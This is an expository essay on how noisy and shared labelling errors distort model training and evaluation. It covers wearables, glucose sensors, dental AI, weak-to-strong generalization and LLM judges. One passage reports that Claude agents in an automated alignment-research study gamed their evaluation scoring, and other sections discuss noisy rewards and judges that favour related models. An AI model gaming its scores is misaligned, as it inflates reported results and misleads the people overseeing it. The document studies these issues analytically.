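Take an item that has a probability *p* of being truly positive. An instrument with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 labels it positive with probability

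0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p

This exceeds one half whenever *p* exceeds one third, so a classifier that learns these labels perfectly will call an item positive even when it has only a 34% chance of being positive.

The hypothetical wristband from the first section is a more extreme case. Its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity 0.40, so it labels an epoch "asleep" with probability 0.60 + 0.35p, which is above one half even when the wearer is certainly awake. The best imitation of this band would label every epoch of the night "asleep", although the band itself is wrong on only 10.5% of epochs. A low overall error rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the noise is harmless, because the error rate has to be below 50% for each true label.

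In the Antwerp study, five of the six wearables detected fewer than half of the wake epochs. If their errors fell at random among those epochs, a classifier trained on enough of their labels would never predict "awake". Real classifiers sometimes do, because a device's errors depend on how much the wearer is moving.

The damage from unequal error rates is easy to repair once the rates are known. A model that estimates the probability of a positive label still ranks items correctly, because items more likely to be truly positive are also more likely to get a positive label. According to *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), the only difficulty is finding the decision threshold. For the wristband, the threshold should be a 77.5% probability of the label "asleep", which is the value of 0.60 + 0.35*p* when *p* is one half.

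Natarajan and colleagues get the same effect by weighting mistakes on the two labels differently during training. On an artificial dataset, their methods were more than 88% accurate with 40% of the labels corrupted. They could measure this accuracy because they had corrupted the labels themselves and still had the originals to test against.

### Errors that depend on the input

These results assume that an item's chance of getting a wrong label depends only on its true class. Few real instruments meet this assumption. A wristband makes most of its mistakes when the wearer lies still, and a judge makes more mistakes on answers that sound right.

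Suppose a band labels 90% of quiet wakefulness "asleep" but nearly always recognizes restless wakefulness. Because the sensor data distinguish the two and most quiet wakefulness is mislabeled, a classifier trained on the band's labels learns to label stillness as sleep. Training on more of the band's labels only reinforces this error.

Input-dependent errors can mislead even when every item's chance of a wrong label is below 50%, a condition called *Massart noise*. Suppose 80% of items are easy and always labeled correctly, while the other 20% are hard and have a 40% chance of a wrong label. Rule A is wrong on 10% of all items, all hard, and Rule B is wrong on only 8%, all easy. If there are two possible labels, A's expected measured error is 10% and B's is 16%, so the less accurate rule scores better.

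| | True error | Disagreement with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 10% | 10% |
| Rule B | 8% | 16% |

B is the better rule, but A fits the labels better. B's mistakes are on items with clean labels, so they all count against it, while many of A's mistakes match wrong labels and count as correct. A classifier that got every item right would still fit the labels better than either, but real models have limited capacity and have to accept some errors to avoid others.

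In the most extreme case, an adversary chooses which examples to corrupt. Diochnos presents a proof by Kearns and Li that no learning method can guarantee an error rate below 10% if the adversary can replace one example in 11. The proof uses two rules that differ only on one kind of item, which makes up 10% of cases. The adversary adds copies of that item with the wrong label until its right and wrong labels are equally common, so the learner cannot tell which rule is correct.

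This bound assumes that an adversary chooses the errors, so it is too pessimistic for most instruments. It still shows how much the location of the errors matters, because a learner can tolerate 40% wrong labels when the flips are random, but 9% is too many when an adversary chooses them.

### Noisy rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, a grader marks each one, and training makes the answers with above-average marks more likely. The grader's J is therefore a right answer's chance of a reward minus a wrong answer's.

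In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) use a simplified model of this process to show that wrong answers eventually die out if J is positive, take over if it is negative, and show no systematic change if it is zero. A positive J below 1 mainly slows training, so training with a grader whose J is 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as with a perfect one. They then added artificial noise to the rewards of a small Qwen model learning to write Python. Its accuracy on held-out problems improved when J was positive and deteriorated when J was negative.

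The derivation gives every wrong answer the same chance of a reward. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 could have a high J overall and still accept one kind of wrong answer every time. We would expect training to favour that kind of answer over right ones, since it earns a reward more often.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied naturally occurring mistakes in test suites used to reward models for writing code. As the theory predicts, training didn't increase the share of wrong programs that passed in any of three model families. But in one run that looked harmless when averaged over all tasks, nearly half of the reward given by mistake went to programs with real bugs, and these bugs were concentrated in a predictable set of tasks.

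### Weak-to-strong generalization

It follows from these results that a model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from, if it can't easily reproduce their errors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with language models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on the small model's labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. The main result is the *performance gap recovered*:

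gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

For example, in a side experiment on recognizing objects in photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old vision model that was right on 56.6% of images. A stronger student model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels. With AlexNet's labels, the student therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points over AlexNet, or 42%.

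Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of it with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. When predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. This last result is discouraging because predicting preferences is the task closest to how companies train chatbots.

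Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, or did harm, when the two models were close in size.

### Which errors a student copies

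In further experiments, Burns and colleagues held the accuracy of the labels constant and varied the pattern of errors. The student became much more accurate than its labels when correct labels were flipped at random, but it improved very little when the errors came from a supervisor it could simulate exactly. In an extreme version, they added the supervisor's verdict to the text of each question so the student could copy it, and the average gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

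Ordinary students copied some errors too. They usually agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which is only possible if they shared some of its mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues warn that this trend may not continue, because future models trained on human text could be very good at predicting human errors.

Later work mostly tries to explain when students improve on their supervisors. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for simple models that a student can do so by smoothing out its supervisor's overfitting, or by using features from pretraining that the supervisor lacks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explains that a student with 60% accuracy and a supervisor with 70% can produce a model with 75% because their knowledge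 differs. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows that the best supervisor for a given student need not be the most accurate, because the student reproduces some kinds of error and filters out others.

This research suggests that developers shouldn't choose a labelling instrument by its accuracy alone. An instrument that is wrong more often, but in ways the model can't learn, may produce a better model.

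Weak labels may also be a smaller problem than a change of setting. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained models to predict preferences on one dataset and tested them on others. Its best method for learning from weak labels was 5.45 points behind a model trained on trusted labels from the new dataset. Training on trusted labels from the old dataset would still have left a gap of 5.22 points, so the weak labels accounted for only 0.23 points. With plain training, they accounted for 1.15 points.

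### How anyone knew the students were better

The researchers could see all these gains only because their test labels were verified. If they had scored the photograph experiment against AlexNet's labels, AlexNet and any student that copied it perfectly would have scored 100%. The better student was right on 7.6% more of the images than AlexNet, so it must have disagreed with AlexNet on at least that many and could have scored no higher than 92.4%.

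Verified labels also helped decide when to stop training. When the gap between the two models was large, students often improved at first and then got worse as they began to fit the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, using correct labels to choose the stopping point recovered 10 percentage points more of the gap than using the supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues call this "cheating" because they want to prepare for a situation where humans can't supply correct labels. They also checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, but kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

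A 2026 follow-up relied even more heavily on verified scores. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent a week on existing methods for training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on labels from a much smaller one, and recovered 23% of the gap. Copies of Claude then worked on the problem for five more days, for about $18,000, and recovered 97%. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, nine copies shared a forum and had access to an evaluation server.

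The 97% probably overstates how well the methods work elsewhere. Anthropic reports that the agents gamed the scoring in ways its researchers hadn't anticipated, and The Decoder reports that the gains vanished in production.

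## When training labels and test labels share the same errors

In the weak-to-strong experiments, verified test labels showed when a student had become more accurate than its supervisor. A project that trains and tests on one unverified instrument has no such labels, and a model that copies the instrument's mistakes will usually score higher than one that avoids them.

### The argument step by step

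1. A measured score counts how often the model agrees with the instrument's labels.
2. The model can predict some of the instrument's errors from its inputs, as with the band that labels quiet wakefulness "asleep".
3. Training teaches the model to reproduce whatever it can predict in the labels, including those errors.
4. The instrument makes the same kinds of error on the test items.
5. On those items, a model that repeats the error gains a mark, and a model that gives the right answer loses one.

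The score can therefore rise while true accuracy stays the same or falls. How much this matters depends on how predictable the errors are. A model can't predict randomly flipped labels, so they make its score too low.

### A formula for agreement

For yes-or-no labels, we can calculate the effect exactly. Let *t* be the model's true accuracy and *a* the instrument's accuracy. The model and the instrument agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be right on a share *ta* of the items and both wrong on a share (1 − *t*)(1 − *a*).

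Usually the errors are related. Let *c* be the covariance of being right, which is the amount by which the share of items both get right exceeds *ta*. Since *t* and *a* are fixed, the share both get wrong must exceed (1 − t)(1 − a) by the same amount. Adding the two shares gives

agreement = ta + (1 − t)(1 − a) + 2c

The table applies this to five models scored against an instrument that is 85% accurate.

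| Model | True accuracy | c | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 100% | 0 | 85% |
| Nearly flawless, with unrelated errors | 95% | 0 | 81.5% |
| Corrects a third of the instrument's errors and copies the rest | 90% | 0.085 | 95% |
| Exact copy of the instrument | 85% | 0.1275 | 100% |
| Copies every error and adds some of its own | 80% | 0.12 | 95% |

The flawless model scores 10 points lower than the model that is right only 80% of the time. Anyone choosing among these models by measured score would pick the exact copy.

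If a model's measured score is higher than the instrument's own accuracy, the model must share some of the instrument's errors. For example, if the instrument is right on 85% of items and the model agrees with it on 95%, both must give the same wrong answer on at least 10% of all items.

### What a score implies about true accuracy

If the instrument's accuracy is known, the same reasoning sets limits on the model's true accuracy. When the model and the instrument give an item the same yes-or-no label, they are both right or both wrong, so their accuracies can differ only because of the items where they disagree. With 95% agreement, they disagree on 5% of items, so the model's true accuracy must be within 5 points of the instrument's. If the instrument is 85% accurate, the model's true accuracy is between 80% and 90%. The table contains a model at each limit, and both score 95%.

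If a model agrees with an instrument 95% of the time and the instrument is 60% accurate, the model is between 55% and 65% accurate. If nobody knows the instrument's accuracy, 95% agreement sets no limit on the model's. The model could be wrong every time, with the instrument also wrong wherever they agree. That is implausible for a sleep tracker, but ruling it out requires evidence other than the agreement score.

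Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, derives the narrowest possible limits of this kind for medical tests. In one example, the reference test has 90% sensitivity and specificity, and a new test agrees with it on 90% of people. The new test's sensitivity and specificity could then be anywhere from 80% to 100%. But if the new test is more likely than not to be wrong whenever the reference is wrong, the upper limit falls to 90%, so the same agreement is weaker evidence that the new test is accurate.

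Obradović applies this to a rapid COVID-19 test, Abbott's BinaxNOW, which missed 15.4% of the infections that a laboratory PCR test had detected. If PCR detects 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, it finds 900 of every 1,000 infected people, and the rapid test finds about 761 of those. If the rapid test also misses the 100 people PCR missed, its true miss rate is 23.9%. The data are consistent with a rate as low as 20%, but not with 15.4%. Shared errors are likely because both tests use swabs from the same part of the body, and a swab that picked up no virus will test negative on both.

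A single classifier's measured performance varies widely with how its errors relate to the reference's. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* describes 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive, with a reference that is right on 90% of each class and a classifier that is right on 80%. The classifier's true sensitivity is therefore 80%, but its measured sensitivity is only 50% if its errors are unrelated to the reference's. If it instead repeats every error the reference makes, the same arithmetic gives 94%.

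The overlap in errors doesn't have to be large to matter. In an example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, the reference test detects half of the infected patients and never gives a false positive. If its results and a new test's results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, the new test appears to have a sensitivity of 96% when its true sensitivity is 80%.

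### False correlations between readings from one device

Noise shared by two measures can also make them correlate when the quantities they measure do not, whereas the unrelated noise in the previous section always weakened the correlation.

Suppose a wristband measures two quantities that are truly unrelated, and that its errors vary as much as the quantities do. Each reading then has a variance of 2, made up of 1 from the quantity and 1 from the error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, perhaps because a loose strap disturbs both readings, the covariance of the readings is 0.6, and

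observed correlation = 0.6 / √(2 × 2) = 0.3

A correlation of 0.3 is large enough to publish in many fields, and recruiting more people would only make it more statistically significant. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* derives the general case, in which a shared error can also push the two readings in opposite directions. If the errors had a correlation of −0.6, a true correlation of 0.6 would disappear.

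### The TILES-2018 sleep benchmark

Feng, Booth and colleagues (2025), in *TILES-2018 Sleep Benchmark Dataset*, released ten weeks of sleep recordings from 139 hospital employees who wore a Fitbit Charge 2. The dataset has no PSG recordings, and the Charge 2's total sleep time could be off by more than three hours in the study of police officers and paramedics. Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the Fitbit's sleep stage from the wearer's minute-by-minute heart rate. They trained it on an earlier group of 210 employees with the same device and tested it on the new group.

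They report macro F1, which combines precision and sensitivity for each stage and then averages the stages equally. According to the results table, the network scored 0.574 when choosing among wake, REM and non-REM sleep, and 0.529 when non-REM was divided into light and deep. (The paper's text gives 0.585 and 0.543.)

The scores are too low for the network to be a close copy of the Fitbit. One likely reason is that wearables also use movement to assign sleep stages, while the network was given only heart rate, so it can't reproduce errors that come from movement data. This makes shared errors less of a problem than in some other projects. But the low scores don't show whether the network is more or less accurate than the Fitbit, because either would lower them.

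The difference by age is harder to interpret. On the four-stage task, the network scored 0.537 for people aged 40 or under and 0.511 for older people, a statistically significant difference. Feng and colleagues suggest that younger people's bodies show clearer signs of each stage, especially REM and deep sleep.

That may be true, but the Fitbit's errors could produce the same gap. Suppose that in both age groups the network is right 80% of the time about whether an epoch is deep sleep, and that its errors are unrelated to the Fitbit's. If the Fitbit is right 85% of the time for younger people and 80% for older people, the formula gives agreement of 71% and 68%. The network would appear to work better for younger people even though only its labels were more accurate. The gap could also appear if the Fitbit's errors were equally common in both groups but easier to predict from heart rate in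 younger people.

The mix of sleep stages could also matter. Deep sleep declines with age, and F1 tends to fall when a label becomes rarer, even if the error rates stay the same. The gap was smaller and not statistically significant (0.577 against 0.566) when the network didn't have to separate light sleep from deep, which suggests the difference lies mainly in deep sleep rather than REM. Unlike more nights of Fitbit data, PSG recordings from a sample of each age group could separate these explanations.

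### A forecaster built on one watch

In the TILES benchmark, the Fitbit supplied both the heart rate and the sleep stages. Wang, Lamoth and Wilhelm (2025), in *Individualized and Interpretable Sleep Forecasting via a two-stage Adaptive Spatial-Temporal Model*, relied even more heavily on a single device. Sixteen women wore a Garmin Vivosmart 5 for 10 to 15 weeks, and the model forecast the 0-to-100 sleep score the watch would give them on later nights. The watch also supplied the 23 candidate inputs, including steps, resting heart rate and its own estimates of deep, light and REM sleep.

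The model used three days of inputs to forecast the next day's score, with a root-mean-square error of 0.216 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best of four existing methods had an error of 0.283. All five methods used the same labels, so this is reasonable evidence that the new model is better at predicting Garmin scores. But the paper calls those scores "ground-truth" and presents the model as a tool for preventive health care.

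Some of the forecaster's success could come from predicting the watch's errors. Suppose a woman's true sleep quality varies at random, so nobody could forecast it. Her watch fits badly, and its errors have a correlation of 0.6 from one night to the next. If the errors vary as much as her sleep does, her scores on successive nights have a correlation of 0.3, by the calculation above. A model could use that correlation to forecast her scores better than chance, even though it couldn't predict how well she will sleep.

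Wang and colleagues also smoothed the sleep scores before building the model. Smoothing usually blends each night's score with those of nearby nights, so tomorrow's smoothed score may partly reflect nights already in the model's input. This would make the score easier to forecast without making sleep itself more predictable.

### Glucose forecasts scored against the sensor

Tan and McBeth (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes*, forecast the readings of a FreeStyle Libre 2 sensor in 25 people with type 1 diabetes. For forecasts half an hour ahead, their best model had an average error of 4.14%. They state that they measured this error against the sensor's readings, not against blood measurements.

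The sensor's error is probably larger than the model's. *Analytical Performance of the FreeStyle Libre 2 Glucose Sensor* found that the sensor's readings differed from capillary blood by an average of 12.9% in healthy men. If that figure held for Tan and McBeth's patients, the forecasts would differ from blood by roughly 9% to 17%, depending on whether the model's errors offset the sensor's or added to them. There is no standard correction, because the healthy men's sensors read too low and those in the trial by Hutchins and colleagues read too high.

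Some of Tan and McBeth's other measures depend more on the sensor being right. They placed each forecast on a grid that doctors designed to judge how dangerous a glucose monitor's errors are, and 96.8% of the best model's forecasts fell in the zone for no clinical risk. But the grid is meant for comparing a monitor with a reference, and they used it to compare a forecast with a monitor, so the figure is a poor guide to risk when the monitor is wrong. Similarly, the model's uncertainty ranges are well calibrated for future sensor readings, but they leave out the sensor's own error, so they would contain the true blood glucose less often.

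### Different labellers, same evidence

A model can share errors with its labels even when a person supplied them, because the person and the model may see the same incomplete evidence. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI that detects inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the test labels came from people reading the same images the model saw, and in one more the source of the labels was unclear. When researchers checked X-rays against tissue from cadavers, a single digital X-ray revealed only 27% of the inflamed roots, and an expert and a model will both miss inflammation that the image doesn't show.

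Alkhattab and Bokhary calculate how this could affect a typical result. Suppose a model reports a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98% against a reader who detects 27% of cases, and the model's output depends on the disease only through what the reader would see. The model then finds 90% of the cases the reader detects and 2% of the cases the reader misses, for a true sensitivity of about 26%. They present this as a scenario, not an estimate, because a model may detect signs that the reader misses, or miss more than the reader does.

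One commercial product family had a sensitivity of 92.3% when judged against people reading the same X-rays, but 47.9% when judged against three-dimensional scans that specialists read without seeing the AI's output. The studies used different patients and the first had only 20 X-rays, so we can't be sure that the choice of reference explains the whole difference. Hiding the AI's output from the readers in the first study wouldn't have prevented their errors, because those came from the X-rays themselves.

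### Judges that favour their own students

Language-model judges can similarly share errors with the models they grade. The simplest case is *self-preference*, in which a judge scores its own answers higher than equally good answers from other models. A model that has learned a false statement may write it in an answer and accept it when grading. Many leaderboards leave the judge out of the rankings to avoid self-preference, but the judge can also influence the ranked models through their training data.

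In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each write answers to 30,000 prompts. They then trained a copy of the same small model on each set of answers, which produced three "students". Each large model then judged contests between the students.

Their measure compares how often a student wins under its own teacher and under the rival student's teacher. For example, if a student wins 60% of contests under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the average is 50%, and its own teacher's figure is 20% above that. The *preference leakage score* averages this excess over the two students. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

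| Who wrote the training answers | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model from the same company and series | 8.9% |
| A model from the same company but a newer series | 2.8% |

Students of GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no leakage (−0.1% for one small model and 1.7% for another). These two judges may score each other's students without bias, or they may have the same preferences. The measure can't distinguish these possibilities because it only detects differences between judges.

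When asked to identify their students, the judges did about as well as guessing, although a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82% of the time. Style appears to explain part of the leakage. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was also lowest on questions with definite answers, such as maths problems.

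Leakage scores alone don't prove that the judges were wrong, since judges can reasonably differ in taste. Li and colleagues therefore examined contests that people had also judged. GPT-4 was 17.8 percentage points more likely to wrongly favour a related student than to wrongly reject one. Changing the judge's prompt didn't reduce this bias.

### Similar mistakes in unrelated models

Two models can make the same mistakes even if neither learned from the other. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures this by extending the agreement formula to multiple-choice questions. If two models have accuracies *t*₁ and *t*₂ on questions with *k* options, and their wrong answers are spread evenly, chance agreement is

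t₁t₂ + (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂) / (k − 1)

With two options, this is the formula above without *c*. The paper's similarity score is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible, as in kappa. Two models that are each 70% accurate on four-option questions should agree on 52% by chance. If they agree on 70%, their similarity is 0.18 / 0.48, or about 0.38. (The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.)

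Nine judge models graded written answers from a range of models without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and this held after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, scored its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B at 71% and Llama 3.1 70B at 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen got 41% right and the Llama got 51%. The written and multiple-choice percentages aren't directly comparable, but the judge ranked the two models in the wrong order.

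*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, on average, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but models from different companies were not always independent. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though neither company had announced a connection.

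Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, grading other models against its answers. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge and understated that of stronger ones. To see why, suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions, a weak model on 60% and a strong one on 90%, and that each model correctly answers every question that a less accurate one does. Suppose also that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same answer 60% of the time.

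| Model | Right with the judge | Wrong with the judge, same answer | Measured score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 12% | 72% | 60% |
| Strong | 80% | 6% | 86% | 90% |

The true gap is 30 points, but the measured gap is 14. The strong model gets no credit for the 10% of questions that it answers correctly but the judge doesn't.

### Held-out data

All the wearable studies above tested their models on data held out from training. Feng and colleagues used a separate group of people. Wang and colleagues tested each woman with a model that hadn't been trained on her sleep scores, although it had adapted to her other readings.

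Held-out data guards against memorization, because a model that has only stored the answers for the people it trained on will score lower on new people. But the new people in these studies wore the same kind of device, running the same kind of algorithm, so a rule such as "stillness means sleep" raised the model's score on them too. Splitting by person therefore tests whether the model has learned the instrument's general behaviour, including its general errors.

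Shared errors can be exposed only if some of the test labels come from an instrument that makes different errors. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such labels in *Rethinking PPG-based Sleep Staging* after generating their own. The PSG data gave only one stage per 30 seconds, so they used an algorithm to estimate the second at which a sleeper changed stage, partly from the optical pulse signal that their models would later use as input. A model could therefore have learned the algorithm's mistakes and scored well by repeating them.

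They checked the generated labels against a separate set of physician-reviewed recordings and found a kappa of 0.81. They also scored models trained on the new labels against the original PSG stages, and accuracy improved by 3.7 to 5.7 percentage points. That gain can't come from copying the algorithm's mistakes, because the original stages don't contain them.

### Averaging over items and judges

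Adding test items reduces only the random variation in the score. With 10,000 items, a measured score of 95% has a margin of sampling error of about 0.4 points. But if the instrument that produced the labels is 85% accurate, the model's true accuracy is between 80% and 90%, and adding items does not narrow that range.

Adding judges helps more, though less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number is

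n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The main panel combined ten judgments, from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. Its error correlation was 0.21, which made it equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. A panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was much more accurate, at 91% to 93% per judge, but its error correlation of 0.56 made it equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Pairs of these judges were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, whereas three independent judges with 92% accuracy would reach 98%.

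Other panels also share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

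Using different kinds of judge doesn't reliably prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, which outputs probabilities instead of text. Hossain and colleagues had more success combining strong and weak models, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six strong ones doubled the panel's independent evidence, from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But on one of the two datasets, a three-judge panel still had the more accurate majority vote.

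These correlations probably overstate how often strong judges make the same mistakes, because the studies count every disagreement with the benchmark's label as an error. When the label is wrong, all the judges that answer correctly are marked wrong together. Suppose three judges are each wrong on an independent 4% of yes-or-no items, and the benchmark's labels are also wrong on a random 4%. Each judge's measured accuracy is then about 92%, and any two judges' errors appear to have a correlation of 0.46, although their real errors are independent.

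Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of labels at random to test the effect of label errors, and the correlation hardly changed. But they report this for the panel of small judges, which are wrong so often that a few bad labels make little difference. To test this for the strongest judges, someone would have to recheck the items they all got "wrong". The same doubt applies to the finding that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

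### When the instrument's reading is the target

Sometimes the developer wants to predict the instrument's reading itself. Some insulin pumps act on a glucose sensor's readings, so a forecast of those readings helps predict what the pump will do. Zakaria and colleagues wanted to know whether WiFi logs could replace an Oura ring. Alkhattab and Bokhary accept labels from the same X-ray if the stated goal is to find dark areas on X-rays rather than to detect disease.

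In these cases the instrument is right by definition. Setting *a* to 1 and *c* to 0 in the formula makes agreement equal to *t*, so the measured score is the true accuracy. The score is valid as long as the conclusions are also about readings.

Papers often start by predicting a device's output and end by drawing conclusions about what the device is meant to measure. Feng and colleagues accurately describe their task as predicting "wearable-derived sleep stage labels", but they attribute the age difference to how people sleep. Tan and McBeth measure error against the sensor, then describe the results in terms of clinical risk. A Garmin owner who wants to predict tomorrow's score on her watch can rely on Wang and colleagues' error of 0.216 if she is similar to the people in the study. That figure doesn't help her judge whether an earlier bedtime will improve her sleep, because a change that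 raises the watch's score may not change how well she sleeps.

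## How errors grow through chains of proxies, selection and repeated training

An instrument's errors can grow after the measurement. Researchers may validate one device against another that is only roughly accurate. Developers may score many candidates and keep the winner, whose score is usually too high. A model may train for several rounds on labels it produced itself, so mistakes from each round carry into the next.

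### Correlations along a chain

Suppose a watch's nightly sleep totals have a correlation of 0.7 with a headband's, and the headband's have a correlation of 0.7 with a sleep laboratory's. It is natural to assume that the watch tracks the laboratory fairly well. But the correlation between watch and laboratory can be anywhere in the range

0.7 × 0.7 ± √((1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.7²)) = 0.49 ± 0.51

which is −0.02 to 1. To see how it could be zero, imagine that the headband's reading is the sum of two unrelated quantities that vary equally: how long someone sleeps and how still they lie. If the laboratory measures only sleep and the watch measures only stillness, each has a correlation of 0.71 with the headband and none with the other.

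If the errors in the links are unrelated, the correlations multiply, so two links of 0.7 give an overall correlation of 0.49 and three give 0.34. If the errors are related, three links of 0.7 can give an overall correlation as low as −0.73. Stronger links narrow the range, and two links of 0.9 guarantee at least 0.62.

For categories such as sleep stages, the disagreement rates at worst add up, as in the previous section. If a watch matches a monitor on 87% of epochs and the monitor matches a laboratory on 87% of the same epochs, the watch must match the laboratory on at least 74%. This minimum isn't guaranteed when the two figures come from different people on different nights, as they usually do.

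### Checking a Fitbit against a portable monitor

Researchers have checked the Fitbit Charge 2, which labelled the TILES-2018 data, through a chain of this kind. *Accuracy of Fitbit Wristbands in Measuring Sleep Stage Transitions* (Liang and Chapa-Martell, 2019) compared it with Sleep Scope, a Japanese medical monitor that records brain waves through a single channel. Twenty-three university students wore both at home. The paper uses Sleep Scope's stages as "ground truth" because earlier work had validated the monitor against PSG, with 86.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.75.

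One of the two studies it cites for those figures, *Comparisons of Portable Sleep Monitors of Different Modalities* (Matsuo, Masuda and colleagues, 2016), tested Sleep Scope on 20 healthy young adults. It reports a kappa of 0.64 but no agreement figure of 86.9%. (The other study is about infants.) In the adults, Sleep Scope measured total sleep well, averaging 404 minutes against PSG's 409, but it recorded only 33 minutes of deep sleep, while PSG recorded 70.

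A table in the same paper fits the paper's other figures only if its rows and columns are swapped. As printed, it appears to show Sleep Scope detecting 70% of deep-sleep epochs. That would be 49 of the 70 minutes, more deep sleep than the monitor recorded in total. With the rows and columns swapped, 70% of the epochs Sleep Scope scored as deep sleep really were deep, and it detected only about a third of all deep sleep.

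Specialists checked and corrected Sleep Scope's automatic stages in the Fitbit study, but this probably didn't fix the problem. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Liang and Chapa Martell, 2018) used the same procedure at the same university, and Sleep Scope measured deep sleep at 5.7% of the night, or about 20 minutes. PSG had measured about 17% in Matsuo and colleagues' volunteers, who were of similar age.

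If the reference device misses deep sleep, the device being tested appears to record too much. In another home study by the same two researchers, summarized by Stucky and colleagues, the Fitbit recorded 40 minutes more deep sleep than Sleep Scope. If Sleep Scope's readings were 37 minutes too low, as Matsuo and colleagues found, the Fitbit recorded only about 3 minutes too much. When Stucky and colleagues compared the Fitbit with PSG directly, it recorded 11 minutes less deep sleep, a difference that was not statistically significant, and a laboratory study they cite found 24 minutes less. Subtracting 40 minutes from the Fitbit's readings to match Sleep Scope would therefore have made them much less accurate.

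Sleep Scope also broke deep sleep into fragments. In the 2019 study, the average chance that a deep-sleep epoch would be followed by another was 35.5% in Sleep Scope's record and 94.9% in the Fitbit's. At those rates, a stretch of deep sleep lasts about 47 seconds according to Sleep Scope and about 10 minutes according to the Fitbit. Liang and Chapa-Martell conclude that the Fitbit misses many changes of stage. They are probably right, because Stucky and colleagues found signs of the same fault when they used PSG, but using Sleep Scope as the reference probably exaggerated how many it misses.

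### An agreement figure credited to the wrong device

Numbers can also change their meaning as papers cite one another. Stucky and colleagues write that the earlier home study of the Fitbit "showed 86.9% agreement", which readers will take as the Fitbit's agreement with Sleep Scope, the reference device. But the two related papers by the same researchers both give 86.9% as Sleep Scope's agreement with PSG. Two different comparisons are very unlikely to have produced the same figure, so Stucky and colleagues almost certainly attributed Sleep Scope's result to the Fitbit.

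In Stucky and colleagues' own data, the Fitbit detected 43% of wake epochs, 53% of light sleep, 55% of REM sleep and 28% of deep sleep. A reader who accepted both versions could combine them and wrongly conclude that the Fitbit matches PSG on at least 74% of epochs.

In their discussion, they also mistakenly describe the Fitbit's "accuracy" of 0.78 for deep sleep in their study as higher than the 0.49 in the laboratory study. The 0.49 is the share of deep-sleep epochs that the Fitbit detected, whereas the 0.78 also counts every epoch of other stages that it correctly didn't label as deep sleep. The comparable figure from their study is 0.28, which is lower than the laboratory figure.

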